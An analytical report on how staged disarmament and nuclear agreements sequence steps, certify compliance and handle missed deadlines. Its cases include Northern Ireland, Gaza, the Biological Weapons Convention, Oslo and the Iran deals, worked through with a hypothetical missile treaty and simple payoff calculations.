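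The British and Irish governments created the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning in 1997, before the Good Friday Agreement. It was led by a Canadian general, John de Chastelain, and belonged to neither side. A paramilitary group could destroy its own weapons while the commission watched, instead of surrendering them to the British. The law also barred anyone from testing the weapons forensically or using them as evidence in court. Without that protection, anyone who disarmed would have been handing over evidence for a prosecution.

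The commission also kept the details secret, because the IRA would not cooperate otherwise. The secrecy made it easier for the IRA to start disarming but harder for it to get anything in return. The parties planned a series of announcements for 21 October 2003, including a third act of disarmament and a unionist response. De Chastelain reported that the IRA had put a larger quantity of arms beyond use, but he could not say what or how much. Trimble decided that this was too little to show his voters and halted the sequence. A second deal failed in December 2004 when Ian Paisley, whose Democratic Unionist Party had overtaken Trimble's, demanded photographs and the IRA refused. A Protestant and a Catholic clergyman watched the final act of disarmament alongside the commission and publicly vouched for it.

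On 26 September 2005 the commission reported that it believed the IRA had disarmed completely. What it had seen destroyed was consistent with estimates by the British and Irish security forces. A few months later, a separate body that monitored paramilitary activity passed on reports that the IRA had kept some weapons. The commission investigated these reports and stood by its finding. It could not have proved that nothing remained, and the parties did not require it to. Paisley took office with Sinn Féin's Martin McGuinness in May 2007. The two main loyalist groups, on the unionist side, disarmed in 2009 and early 2010.

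The commission made it possible to confirm disarmament but probably did not cause it. The first act of disarmament followed the arrest of three Irish republicans in Colombia and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which hardened American opinion against armed groups. The last followed a large bank robbery that police blamed on the IRA and a murder in Belfast involving IRA members, both of which damaged Sinn Féin. By then Sinn Féin was the largest nationalist party in Northern Ireland and had more to gain from winning votes than from the IRA keeping its weapons.

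### Gaza: a plan that each side reads in a different order

Donald Trump's plan, announced on 29 September 2025, began with an exchange. Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, would return all its hostages within 72 hours of Israel's acceptance. Israel would then release 250 prisoners serving life sentences and 1,700 detainees. Hamas has since returned all the hostages, and the ceasefire ended the heaviest fighting.

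The plan was much less exact about the harder exchange, Israeli withdrawal for Hamas's disarmament. In the text annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803 (2025)*, Israeli forces withdraw under "standards, milestones, and timeframes linked to demilitarization" that Israel, an international force, the plan's guarantors and the United States still had to agree on. Independent monitors would verify that Hamas's weapons were permanently out of use. Israel could keep troops along a security perimeter until Gaza was "properly secure", but the plan did not specify who would decide that. If Hamas delayed, the rest of the plan would go ahead in areas Israel had handed to the international force.

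Nothing like this had happened by May 2026. That month, the Board of Peace, which Trump chairs and which oversees the plan, told the Security Council that Hamas's refusal to disarm was "the principal obstacle", according to JNS's *Board of Peace asks UN members to pressure Hamas to disarm*.

On 30 July Hamas accepted a 15-point roadmap, which The National's *Read Gaza Board of Peace's Hamas disarmament plan in full* (2026) reproduces. It sets out this order:

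1. Israel and Hamas complete what they still owe under the ceasefire. A detailed timetable follows within 14 days after all parties approve the roadmap, unless the verification committee extends the period.
2. A committee of Palestinian administrators enters Gaza and takes over from Hamas, and the international force deploys.
3. Hamas gives up its heavy weapons, depots, weapons factories and tunnels in phases, linked to a phased Israeli withdrawal.

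A verification committee representing the guarantors, the Board and the force has to certify each phase before the next begins. The weapons go into storage under the Palestinian administrators, and none go to Israel.

The roadmap therefore uses slices and a third-party deposit, and it begins with steps that Israel could later reverse. Its weak point is the start, because the 14-day period starts only once all parties approve. The Board had announced an agreed order of steps without the agreement of Israel, which had to allow the first of them. JNS's *Inside the growing rift between Israel and Trump's Board of Peace* recounts that on 9 August the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told his cabinet that Israel did not accept the document.

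Israel says that Hamas is the obstacle and that its troops will not withdraw before Hamas has really disarmed. Kobi Michael, an Israeli researcher quoted by JNS, objects that the roadmap separates heavy weapons from light ones and leaves the weapons in Gaza. Israel also opposes letting the administrators enter until Hamas begins disarming, according to a report by the Israeli broadcaster KAN cited in Yeni Şafak's *Israel approves trial deployment of International Stabilization Force in Gaza*.

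Hamas says it has taken every step required of it and that Israel is blocking the agreement. Xinhua's *Hamas accuses "Board of Peace" of failing to bring technocratic committee* (2026) reports that a Hamas spokesman said on 28 November that the group was ready to hand all government to the committee. He blamed the committee's absence on the Board's weakness in dealing with Israel.

In its second report, of 17 November 2026, the Board blamed both sides but asked more of Israel than it had in the first. It warned, "Neither party may treat the other's delay as license for its own inaction." According to the Times of Israel's *Board of Peace delivers bleak update to Security Council*, the Board complained that Israel had not let the administrators in or approved the training and deployment of police, and that this had delayed the international force. The Board also criticised Israeli strikes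 and continued military activity by Hamas.

The text of the original plan supports part of each account. Israel is right that the plan ties its withdrawal to demilitarisation, and it has grounds to doubt that keeping weapons in a Gaza storeroom meets the plan's requirement to put them permanently out of use. But the plan did not require disarmament before the administrators could enter, and it called for the international force to deploy immediately. Hamas has accepted a roadmap, but it gave up little by doing so, because it does not have to hand over any weapons until other parties have acted.

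Israel will not admit the administrators until Hamas begins to disarm, but under the roadmap Hamas does not begin to disarm until the administrators have entered. While this continues, nobody can find out whether Hamas intends to honor what it has signed. Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's envoy, similarly said that Israeli strikes delay the testing of Hamas's promises, according to Arab News' *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to*.

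The Board put more pressure on Israel after the November report. Mladenov wrote to Netanyahu that the Board might give up its role in Gaza (Weiss, *Board of Peace warns Netanyahu that Israel must fulfill its obligations*, 2026). On 29 November Israel approved a first "pilot" deployment of the international force, with a narrower mandate than the Security Council had given it (Al-Monitor, *Israel approves limited International Stabilization Force mission to enter Gaza*, 2026). Israel defined the force's only mission as disarming Hamas. Netanyahu then said that Hamas now had to meet the test of "verified action, not words" (JNS, *Board of Peace briefs Trump on latest Gaza developments, Kushner says*, 2026).

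The approval removed one obstacle but left the loop in place. The Times of Israel's *Top Board of Peace envoy* (2026) points out that it did not cover the police or the administrators who are supposed to receive the weapons. Approval also does not guarantee that the force will arrive. The Express Tribune's *Israeli cabinet approves entry of int'l stabilization force into Gaza* (2026) reported similar news in July, and the force had still not deployed by mid-November. The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace hails Gaza 'turning point'* argues that disarmament would remain Hamas's choice even with troops on the ground, because the contributing countries are unlikely to fight for it. On 30 November the Hamas leader Khalil al-Hayya said the group would continue its "project of jihad".

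### Comparing the cases

| Case | First mover | Certifier | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, Agreed Framework | North Korea froze its reactors and the United States sent oil; full inspection came later | IAEA | Full inspection had not begun after eight years | Collapsed in 2002–03 |
| North Korea, Six-Party Talks | Paired steps by both sides | Never settled for the declaration | The second phase was due by the end of 2007 and never finished | Collapsed in 2009 |
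| Northern Ireland (IRA) | Disputed; unionists shared power before the IRA disarmed | Independent commission | Five years and four months after the target | Disarmament in 2005, stable power-sharing from 2007 |
| Gaza | Disputed; Israel says Hamas, the roadmap puts the administrators and the force before disarmament | Verification committee drawn from the guarantors, the Board and the force | No disarmament nearly fourteen months into the ceasefire | Stalled as of 1 December 2026 |

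The value of the weapons to their owners probably mattered more to the outcome than whether the first steps were reversible. Unionists could go first in Northern Ireland because Britain could suspend the government, which it did four times. The first steps in North Korea were just as reversible, but that deal collapsed, so reversibility does not explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The IRA's guns became a burden to Sinn Féin as its vote grew, whereas a nuclear weapon became more useful to North Korea as its relations with the United States worsened. Hamas's position is closer to North Korea's, because its weapons help it keep control of part of Gaza. Three conflicts are too few to settle the point, and these differ in many other ways.

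The cases give better evidence about certifiers. In Northern Ireland, both governments had set up the commission before the quarrel over order began, and each side kept dealing with it, with interruptions, through the suspensions. In the Six-Party Talks, the parties tried to agree on how to check North Korea's declaration only after it had been delivered, when each already knew which answer would suit it. The Board that created the Gaza committee also negotiated the roadmap, which Israel rejects, so Israel could find it hard to accept even a fair finding from the committee.

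A drafter can check for a loop like Gaza's before anyone signs by listing every step and, beside each one, the steps that each party says must come first. If following Astria's and Belmark's lists together leads back to the starting step, the agreement has no first step. The least risky place to break the loop is usually the step that the party taking it could most easily reverse. In Gaza that may be the training of police in Egypt, which the Board says would not require Israel to give up any territory, and which Israel could halt if Hamas then kept its weapons.

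## Deciding what happens if verification does not come

The default rule determines what each side receives if the finding needed to start the next stage never comes. It also affects the chance of a finding, because a party that would do better under the default than in the next stage has a reason to obstruct verification.

### What blocking verification is worth

If verification does not come, drafters can let the interim stage continue, start the next stage anyway on a long-stop date, let the agreement lapse, bring back earlier penalties, or have a named body decide.

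In the tightening version of the missile treaty, Belmark again receives 3 a year in the interim stage and 2 a year in the final one, so an immediate finding is worth 20 to it. Suppose it can block the finding, and the default rule applies after five years. If the final stage opens then anyway, Belmark collects 3 a year for five years and 2 a year after that:

3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66) + 0.59 × 20 = 24.1

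In the relaxing version, Belmark has already destroyed 150 missiles and is waiting for Astria to lift the embargo. Suppose Belmark receives 1 a year until then and 4 a year afterwards, so an immediate finding is worth 40. The table also assumes that Belmark would lose 1 a year if penalties returned, and that a named body is equally likely to open the next stage or leave the interim stage in place.

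| If there is no finding after five years | Value of blocking, tightening stage | Value of blocking, relaxing stage |
|---|---|---|
| Interim stage continues | 30 | 10 |
| Next stage opens | 24.1 | 27.7 |
| Agreement lapses | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| Earlier penalties return | 6.4 | −1.8 |
| Named body decides | 27.0 | 18.9 |
| *For comparison: an immediate finding* | *20* | *40* |

Belmark does better by blocking verification under three of the five rules with a tightening stage. With a relaxing stage, if it has nothing to hide, it does better by cooperating under all five. If it has kept missiles that inspectors would find, it cannot get a favourable finding, so the long-stop date is the best rule for it.

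Astria can obstruct too. In the relaxing version, the 150 missiles are gone, so Astria already has what it wanted and a lapse would do it little harm. Returning penalties would fall on Belmark alone. If the interim stage simply continues, Astria can keep the embargo indefinitely by having its member of the commission vote no. Only a long-stop date, or a body that Astria does not control, limits what it can gain by delay. A party waiting for relief therefore has good reason to ask for a long-stop date, while a party granting relief has good reason to ask for penalties that can return.

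In the tightening version, a lapse puts strong pressure on Belmark because Belmark would lose an interim stage it likes. But Astria would also lose its interim benefits, so Belmark may not believe that Astria will let the treaty end.

Unlike an automatic rule, a named body can consider why there is no finding. However, it favours the side its members sympathise with or, if they must be unanimous, the side that prefers the status quo. With a tightening stage, Belmark would still get 24.1 for blocking even if the body were certain to open the next stage after five years, the same as with a fixed date. The body can make obstruction unprofitable only if it can impose a penalty.

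### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

Since 1975 the Biological Weapons Convention has banned its members from developing or holding biological weapons, but it has no system for checking compliance. It is a staged agreement only in a loose sense, because it did not schedule a verification stage. Its members have tried to add verification since 1991, and the ban has stayed in force throughout. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while it was a member.

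In 1991 the members set up a committee of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. It met four times in 1992 and 1993. The experts listed 21 measures, ranging from satellite surveillance and reading scientific publications to interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring inside facilities. They then assessed how much information each measure would provide, whether it could distinguish banned work from permitted work, how much money and staff it would need, and how far it would expose commercial secrets. In September 1993 they concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the Convention and could be useful "to varying degrees" in increasing confidence.

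Between 1995 and 2001, an Ad Hoc Group held 24 sessions to negotiate a legally binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Under its draft, a new organisation would regularly visit declared biological facilities and investigate suspicious ones. Governments disagreed about how far the visits should go and about export controls, and in March 2001 the chairman proposed a compromise in a 210-page text. In July the George W. Bush administration rejected both the text and the approach behind it, arguing that the protocol would not improve compliance and would harm American security and commercial interests. Critics, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, replied that the decision undermined efforts against the same weapons the United States was warning about.

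The American objection resembles the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, since inspectors in a biotechnology plant may learn far more than whether it makes weapons. The default rule made the objection easier to act on, because the United States could reject the protocol and still keep the ban on others' weapons, though it gave up the chance to inspect them. If the ban had been due to lapse without a protocol, the United States would have had to choose between an imperfect protocol and no ban. That might have produced a protocol, but it might also have ended the ban in 2001.

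The members did not return to verification until 2022, when their Ninth Review Conference created a working group. Its mandate covers seven topics, including compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the group made only modest progress in its February 2026 session. By the end of the next session, on 21 August, delegates had agreed on most of the draft report, including almost all of its section on verification. However, that section concerns what future discussions of verification might cover, so inspections will still be far off even if the members adopt it.

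The working group also has its own long-stop date. When the August session closed, it had five working days left before its mandate expired, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) by Richard Guthrie, who has reported on these meetings for many years. The United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026) lists the last session for 7–11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about an agreement but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie observes that negotiators reach final compromises only when time is very short, but that some have failed because they left too much for the final days.

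### The Oslo Accords: a date without a clear consequence

In the Oslo Accords, Israel and the PLO did set a date, 4 May 1999, for agreeing on a permanent settlement. Their *Declaration of Principles on Interim Self-Government Arrangements* (1993) provided for an elected Palestinian authority in the West Bank and Gaza for a transitional period of no more than five years. The final step depended on the parties' agreement rather than a certifier's finding, but it raised the same question of what would happen if the condition was not met.

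Talks on the permanent settlement were due to begin by May 1996. The parties postponed them repeatedly, according to Palquest's *Overall Chronology*, and had no agreement by that date.

Lawyers disagreed about what would follow. Joel Singer, who had negotiated the accords for Israel, argued at a Washington Institute event that they had no expiry clause and that the status quo would hold until the parties reached a permanent agreement. Israel's UN mission made the same case in its *Letter dated 19 April 1999*. It cited an article forbidding either side to change the status of the territories "pending the outcome of the permanent status negotiations", and argued that the accords described 4 May only as an "aim" or "mutual goal". It added that the existing arrangements had continued when the parties missed earlier target dates in 1994 and 1997.

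The opposing argument, which the American lawyer Herbert Hansell summarised for the Washington Institute, was that the accords had to end after five years because they limited the interim institutions to that term. But ending the accords would presumably also have ended the rights the Palestinians had gained. No outside body could settle the disagreement because, as another Washington Institute analysis pointed out, the parties had agreed to resolve questions about the permanent settlement by negotiation, without third parties.

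Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, had threatened to declare a state on 4 May. *Palestinians Shelve Statehood Declaration--for Now* (Los Angeles Times, 1999) reported that Palestinian leaders put off the decision on 29 April until after Israel's elections, avoiding what would probably have been fierce Israeli retaliation. Arafat's and the Palestinian legislators' terms ended on 4 May, but they stayed in office. Arafat said "Every day is May 4" in a speech about the postponement, according to a Washington Institute article published a year later.

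Continuation favoured Israel, which by Palquest's figures kept direct control of 58% of the West Bank's land even after a further agreement in September 1999. In its letter, Israel emphasised that 97% of West Bank Palestinians lived under Palestinian rule. Both figures can be true because most Palestinians lived in a small part of the territory. Israel also blamed the Palestinians for refusing its invitations to negotiate. But whoever was responsible for the missing agreement, the Palestinians needed a new stage to get a state, and the date gave them no right to one.

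### Iran: a date that did not need the finding

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the JCPOA, agreed that Transition Day would arrive after eight years even if the IAEA had not reached its broader conclusion about Iran's nuclear material. An earlier conclusion would bring the date forward. Several UN restrictions worked the same way. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, limits on missile technology and a freeze on certain assets would end after eight years or on the IAEA's conclusion, and an arms embargo after five years or on the conclusion, whichever came first.

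These dates protected Iran against governments that might have preferred that the finding never be made. They also meant that the reward for cooperating with inspectors shrank every year. With the discount factor from the missile treaty, relief worth 40 on the day it begins is worth 17 if it is eight years away, so an immediate finding would add 23. With one year left, an immediate finding would add only 4.

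On Transition Day, the UN limits would end automatically. The EU had to lift a further set of sanctions, leaving the rest until ten years after the deal took effect. The United States had suspended many of its sanctions by presidential waiver. According to EEAS's implementation plan, it now had to "seek" legislation to end them, and Iran had to "seek" ratification of the Additional Protocol. Both governments could meet these obligations even if the legislation and ratification never came.

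By October 2023 the United States had left the deal and Iran had been exceeding its limits for four years. In July 2022, according to USIP, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had said Iran's programme was "galloping ahead" and his agency had "very limited visibility". The eight years ended in October 2023 without the IAEA having reached its broader conclusion.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) announced on 14 September that they would keep their sanctions. The UK government's *E3 statement ahead of Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Transition Day* (2023) put Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium at more than 18 times the permitted amount. The E3 called their decision fully compliant with the deal and said they would reverse it if Iran returned to its commitments. The EU's foreign policy chief, who coordinated the deal, consulted the other participants but reported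 in the EEAS's *JCPoA* (2023) that they disagreed and the issue was unresolved. On 17 October, the EU took the steps needed to keep its own sanctions, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

The UN restrictions on Iran's missiles ended on time the next day. The date alone ended only the obligations that expired automatically, and a government had to act to end the others. Iran therefore got part of the promised relief even though the finding had not been made, and the E3 withheld another part even though no one had ruled that they were entitled to.

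### Snapback: penalties that a veto could not stop

The same resolution contained a second default rule, the snapback clause. If a participating state reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. If no member proposed that vote within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Iran stated that it would treat the return of the sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments.

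Snapback was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, along with the remaining UN measures, unless someone used it first. Because the procedure took thirty days, the Europeans had to start it by mid-September or lose the option.

In July 2025 the E3 offered to extend the clause to allow more time for diplomacy. The Arms Control Association reports in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* that Iran had to resume talks with the United States, meet its obligations to the IAEA and deal with its highly enriched uranium in return. The two sides met again in August but did not agree, according to the association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later said Iran had made "good and doable proposals" of its own.

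The E3 used the clause on 28 August. In their letter, they cited IAEA figures from May that put Iran's enriched uranium at 8,413 kg, about 28 times the limit. Of this, 409 kg was enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. On 19 September, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions off, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

Iran, Russia and China called the procedure "null and void" and say Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025. The E3 reject both claims in their *Letter dated 20 November 2025*, saying they followed every step the resolution required. IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* reports Iran's main argument, which is that the E3 had in effect left the deal through their own policies and so lost the right to use the clause. The E3 made this argument easier to make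 when they withheld relief on Transition Day in 2023.

The clause stopped permanent members from vetoing the return of sanctions, but they could still block the decisions needed to enforce them. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reported that the Council committee overseeing the sanctions did not meet in the year after it was restored, because Russia and China blocked its work. The Secretary-General proposed experts to monitor compliance, but the Council never approved them, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). On 17 September 2026 eleven members voted to extend the experts' mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) quotes Britain's ambassador insisting that the sanctions remained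 "fully in force". Drafters who want penalties to return automatically should ensure that monitoring does too.

The return of sanctions did not bring inspectors back, but the main damage to inspection had come earlier. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to visit it on 13 June. That morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in later. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025, before the sanctions returned. Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November, according to the IAEA's latest report, as published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). The IAEA's board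 had passed a resolution on Iran the same day, so the return of sanctions may not have been the only reason.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November 2026 that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter and that Iran's highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. The IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The threat of restoring penalties can discourage obstruction. Once the E3 had restored them, they had less left to threaten Iran with, and Iran had less to lose by keeping inspectors out.

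### Does a fixed date solve the problem?

A fixed date ends some kinds of waiting. The UN's missile restrictions on Iran ended on schedule even though the deal had largely broken down, and no party had to persuade a certifier first. The approaching expiry of snapback also forced the E3 to decide whether to use it, after more than five years of using the deal's slower dispute procedure without result.

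A date works only if the agreement specifies what happens on it and the parties cannot easily avoid it. The Oslo Accords did not specify what would happen on their dates. Even a clear date is weak when the parties are willing to move it, as the parties to the 2013 interim deal with Iran did and as the EU has done with parts of its AI Act.

The more serious objection is that a stage that nobody can check may begin on the date. How much this matters depends on why there is no finding. In the version of the missile treaty with an embargo, lifting the embargo is better for the two states together if the probability that Belmark is hiding missiles is below 25%. Suppose Astria initially puts that probability at 20%. If the commission had full access but its sensor never worked, Astria has learned nothing about Belmark's honesty, so its estimate is still 20% and lifting the embargo on the date is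 reasonable.

If Belmark refused access, the answer changes. Suppose an honest Belmark would refuse 20% of the time, perhaps because it fears spying, and a cheating one 90% of the time. The probability that it is hiding missiles is then

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.53

This is more than twice the acceptable level, so lifting the embargo on a set date anyway would reward the refusal. The 20% chance that an honest Belmark would refuse is a guess, and Iraq shows that a state may obstruct inspectors even when it has few weapons left to hide. But that chance would have to be about two-thirds before the probability fell back to 25%.

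A tightening stage can make hidden weapons matter more once the long-stop date arrives. Suppose Belmark has 50 missiles that are not on its list, giving it 250 to Astria's 200 during the freeze. If both states cut their declared missiles to 50 on the long-stop date, Belmark will have 100 to Astria's 50, twice as many. Astria would probably refuse to make the cut, and the treaty would end. A smaller step would be easier to accept. If both cut to 150, Belmark would have 200 to Astria's 150, a ratio not much higher than under the freeze.

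Drafters can also make the date depend on access. In an agreement with a relaxing stage, the clock could pause while the party waiting for relief keeps inspectors out. That party would still be protected if the certifier never reached a conclusion, but it could no longer gain by refusing entry. With a tightening stage, pausing the clock would reward the party that prefers the interim stage, so refusing access should instead bring a penalty or give the other side the right to leave. Inspectors can report whether they were let in much more easily than whether a list is complete, so this test requires less judgement than the trigger.

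Under such a clause, Transition Day would not have come in October 2023, because by then Iran had stopped allowing the IAEA to monitor its commitments under the deal. Iran might never have signed a deal with that clause, or would at least have wanted a matching one against the other side. The United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions a year before Iran began to exceed the limits.

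## Handling requests for more time

If the trigger is still unmet at the deadline, the parties can set the default rule aside and agree on a later date. This is often sensible, because refusing an extension may end an interim stage that works. But the same reasoning applies at the next deadline, so the parties can keep extending the agreement for decades without deciding to make the interim stage permanent.

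### Judging a request

Suppose the missile treaty reaches the end of its fifth year with no finding, and Belmark asks for two more years. Astria can work through five questions.

1. What have the parties achieved lately? Two years ago the commission had twelve open questions about the lists, and now it has nine. At that pace it needs six more years, and probably longer, since the last questions tend to be the hardest.
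2. What remains in dispute? Time helps with work, such as searching a factory's records. It does much less for a question that needs a decision, such as whether Belmark will let inspectors into a tunnel.
3. Who gains from delay? If Belmark does better under the freeze than after the cut, it has a reason to ask for more time whatever the state of the work.
4. What grows outside the limits? The freeze covers missiles but not the warheads on them. If Belmark refits 40 missiles a year to carry three warheads instead of one, it adds 80 warheads a year. A later cut to 50 missiles could then leave it with 150 warheads instead of 50.
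5. What should Astria ask for in return? The most useful concessions speed up the remaining work or stop the growth outside the limits.

A rough calculation can combine the answers. After five years without a finding, the chance of one in the next year is about 4%, by the earlier estimate. Suppose the treaty will end after one more year unless there is a finding. That year is worth 1 to Astria for the freeze and 0.04 × 0.9 × 40, or about 1.4, for the chance of reaching the final stage, which makes 2.4 in total. If Astria would lose 3 by not building missiles to match Belmark's new warheads, it should refuse the extra year. But if Belmark offers its factory records, and they raise the chance of a finding to 10%, the year is worth 4.6 and Astria should accept.

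Astria should count only the losses it would avoid by refusing the request. If Belmark would add the warheads anyway, and Astria would not build more missiles in response, the extra warheads are bad for Astria but give it no reason to end the freeze.

### Iran, 2013–15: five extensions and a final deal

Iran and six world powers agreed the Joint Plan of Action in Geneva on 24 November 2013. It took effect on 20 January 2014 for six months, renewable by mutual consent, and the negotiators extended it five times. Under the plan, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, installed no more enrichment centrifuges and gave the IAEA daily access to its two enrichment plants. It also began to dilute or convert its uranium enriched to 20%, from which a state can reach weapons grade fairly quickly. In return, Iran received sanctions relief worth about $7 billion, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen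 money.

| Agreed on | New deadline | What the extension added |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2014 | 24 November 2014 | Iran would turn 25 kg of 20% uranium oxide into reactor fuel and dilute about 3 tonnes of very low-enriched uranium; it received another $2.8 billion |
| 24 November 2014 | 30 June 2015, with a political framework due by the end of March | Iran would turn another 35 kg into fuel, limit research on advanced centrifuges and give inspectors more access to centrifuge factories; it received $700 million a month |
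| 30 June 2015 | 7 July | Nothing new |
| 7 July 2015 | 10 July | Nothing new |
| 10 July 2015 | 13 July | Nothing new |

They announced the final deal, the JCPOA, on 14 July 2015, nearly eighteen months after the six-month period began.

Iran received $700 million a month throughout the extensions, and it made further concessions in each of the two long ones. These limited capabilities that Iran could still have expanded. Putting its 20% oxide into fuel plates made it much harder to turn the oxide back into the gas that centrifuges use. The second extension also limited research on better centrifuges, which would have let Iran enrich faster without installing more of them.

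The two sides also had fewer points in dispute over time. In July 2014 they were far apart on how much enrichment Iran could keep. According to the American account of the framework they reached on 2 April 2015, Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 and its low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg. In July 2015 the negotiators were arguing mainly about the timing of sanctions relief and the UN arms embargo.

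Neither side could be content with the interim stage. The White House estimated in 2013 that oil sanctions were costing Iran about $5 billion a month in lost revenue, roughly seven times the relief it was receiving. Hassan Rouhani had won the presidency that year after promising better relations with the outside world, and he needed more relief than this. The United States wanted a much smaller enrichment programme. The nonproliferation expert David Albright estimated that diluting the 20% uranium would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for a bomb from 1–1.6 months to only about two months. Many members of Congress also wanted new sanctions and could argue for them again at each extension.

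By November 2014 the negotiators had missed two deadlines, and that month they extended the talks by seven months, after an earlier extension of four. Critics reasonably feared that Iran was playing for time, but it was gaining little by waiting. Its stock of 20% enriched uranium in gas form had already fallen from about 209 kg to zero, and inspectors could verify all this.

### The memorandum of 2026: sixty days for talks that barely began

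The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. In June the United States and Iran signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding, which gave them sixty days to negotiate a final deal and allowed them to extend that period if both agreed.

Reports of the signing date differ. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) had the signing set for Friday 19 June. Brennan, El-Bawab and Shalvey (2026), in *Iran live updates*, quote a White House official who said Vice President JD Vance and Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, had signed digitally on Sunday 14 June. Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, then signed on Wednesday 17 June, and the official said the memorandum was now in effect. 17 June is therefore the best date. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary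 U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) reports the same day, although the copy it published leaves the date blank.

Under the memorandum, the United States would begin lifting its naval blockade immediately and finish within 30 days. It would also issue waivers for Iranian oil exports and make frozen Iranian funds available. Iran would restore shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Until the final deal, Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region. The final deal would set a schedule for ending all sanctions and decide what would happen to Iran's enriched uranium. At a minimum, Iran would dilute it on site under IAEA supervision.

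The two governments left the monitoring to an "executive mechanism" without deciding who would sit on it or what it could do. They also had no default rule for what would happen when the sixty days ended.

A dispute over the order of steps began almost at once. Under paragraph 13, talks on the final deal could start once the parties had begun to implement five paragraphs, covering the ceasefire, the blockade, shipping, oil waivers and frozen funds, and as long as they kept implementing them. But Tehran said the talks would begin only after the blockade had ended and the funds were unfrozen, according to Iran International's *World leaders welcome Iran-US deal, back path to final agreement* (2026). Ali Bahreini, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said on 23 June that all five paragraphs had to be carried out in full before any talks about the nuclear programme or the IAEA's role.

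The wording supports the American reading, because it required only a beginning. On Iran's reading, if the blockade took the full 30 days to lift, half the time for nuclear talks would be gone. Even the full 60 days was short, given that nuclear talks had taken nearly 18 months in 2014 and 2015. Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran's nuclear program* (2026) said the deal left "little runway" for the nuclear dispute.

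The paragraph on frozen funds was circular, because the talks could not begin until the two sides had started implementing it, but they were to agree during the talks on how to release the money. The published versions also differ on when the funds were due. In NPR's copy, the United States had to make them available "upon the implementation of this MoU". In Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), a full stop before those words makes them apply to agreeing on the procedures instead. An American official had read the text aloud to reporters before anyone published it, and Axios' *READ* (2026) warned that its own transcript might have the punctuation wrong.

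After a first round of talks in Switzerland, Vance said on 22 June that Iran had agreed to let IAEA inspectors back into the country. The US Treasury issued a sixty-day licence for Iranian oil the same day, and JNS's *Iran* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent citing this supposed commitment as one of the reasons. The next day, according to AFP's *Iran Says Won't Allow UN Inspectors At Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026), Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, denied that there were any plans for the agency to inspect the bombed sites. The United States had granted relief in return for a promise that Iran denied making, when it could have waited for Iran to confirm the promise in writing.

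The memorandum broke down over shipping before the nuclear talks made progress. Iran accused the United States of violating it by opening a lane through the strait outside Iranian control, and attacked ships that used it. Fighting resumed on 8 July, three weeks after the presidents signed. According to *Mediators seek to revive US-Iran deal, open Hormuz for 60 days* (Abushamala, 2026), the United States bombed Iran for 13 consecutive days that month, and by early August mediators were proposing another sixty days.

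The American Conservative's *U.S.–Iran MOU Deadline Expires* gives Monday 17 August as the end of the sixty days. A Saudi broadcaster reported that day that the two sides had agreed to an extension. Baqaei replied that they had never started negotiating, so "the 60-day issue is not relevant". Officials had met in Switzerland, but on Iran's reading of paragraph 13, talks on a final deal could not have begun.

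An extension would have done little good at that point. The parties had settled nothing on the nuclear programme since June, and each seems to have thought waiting would help it. By late August Trump preferred economic pressure, while Iran was using the strait to put pressure on him. Inspectors had no access to the main sites, so nobody could check whether Iran was keeping its nuclear programme as it was.

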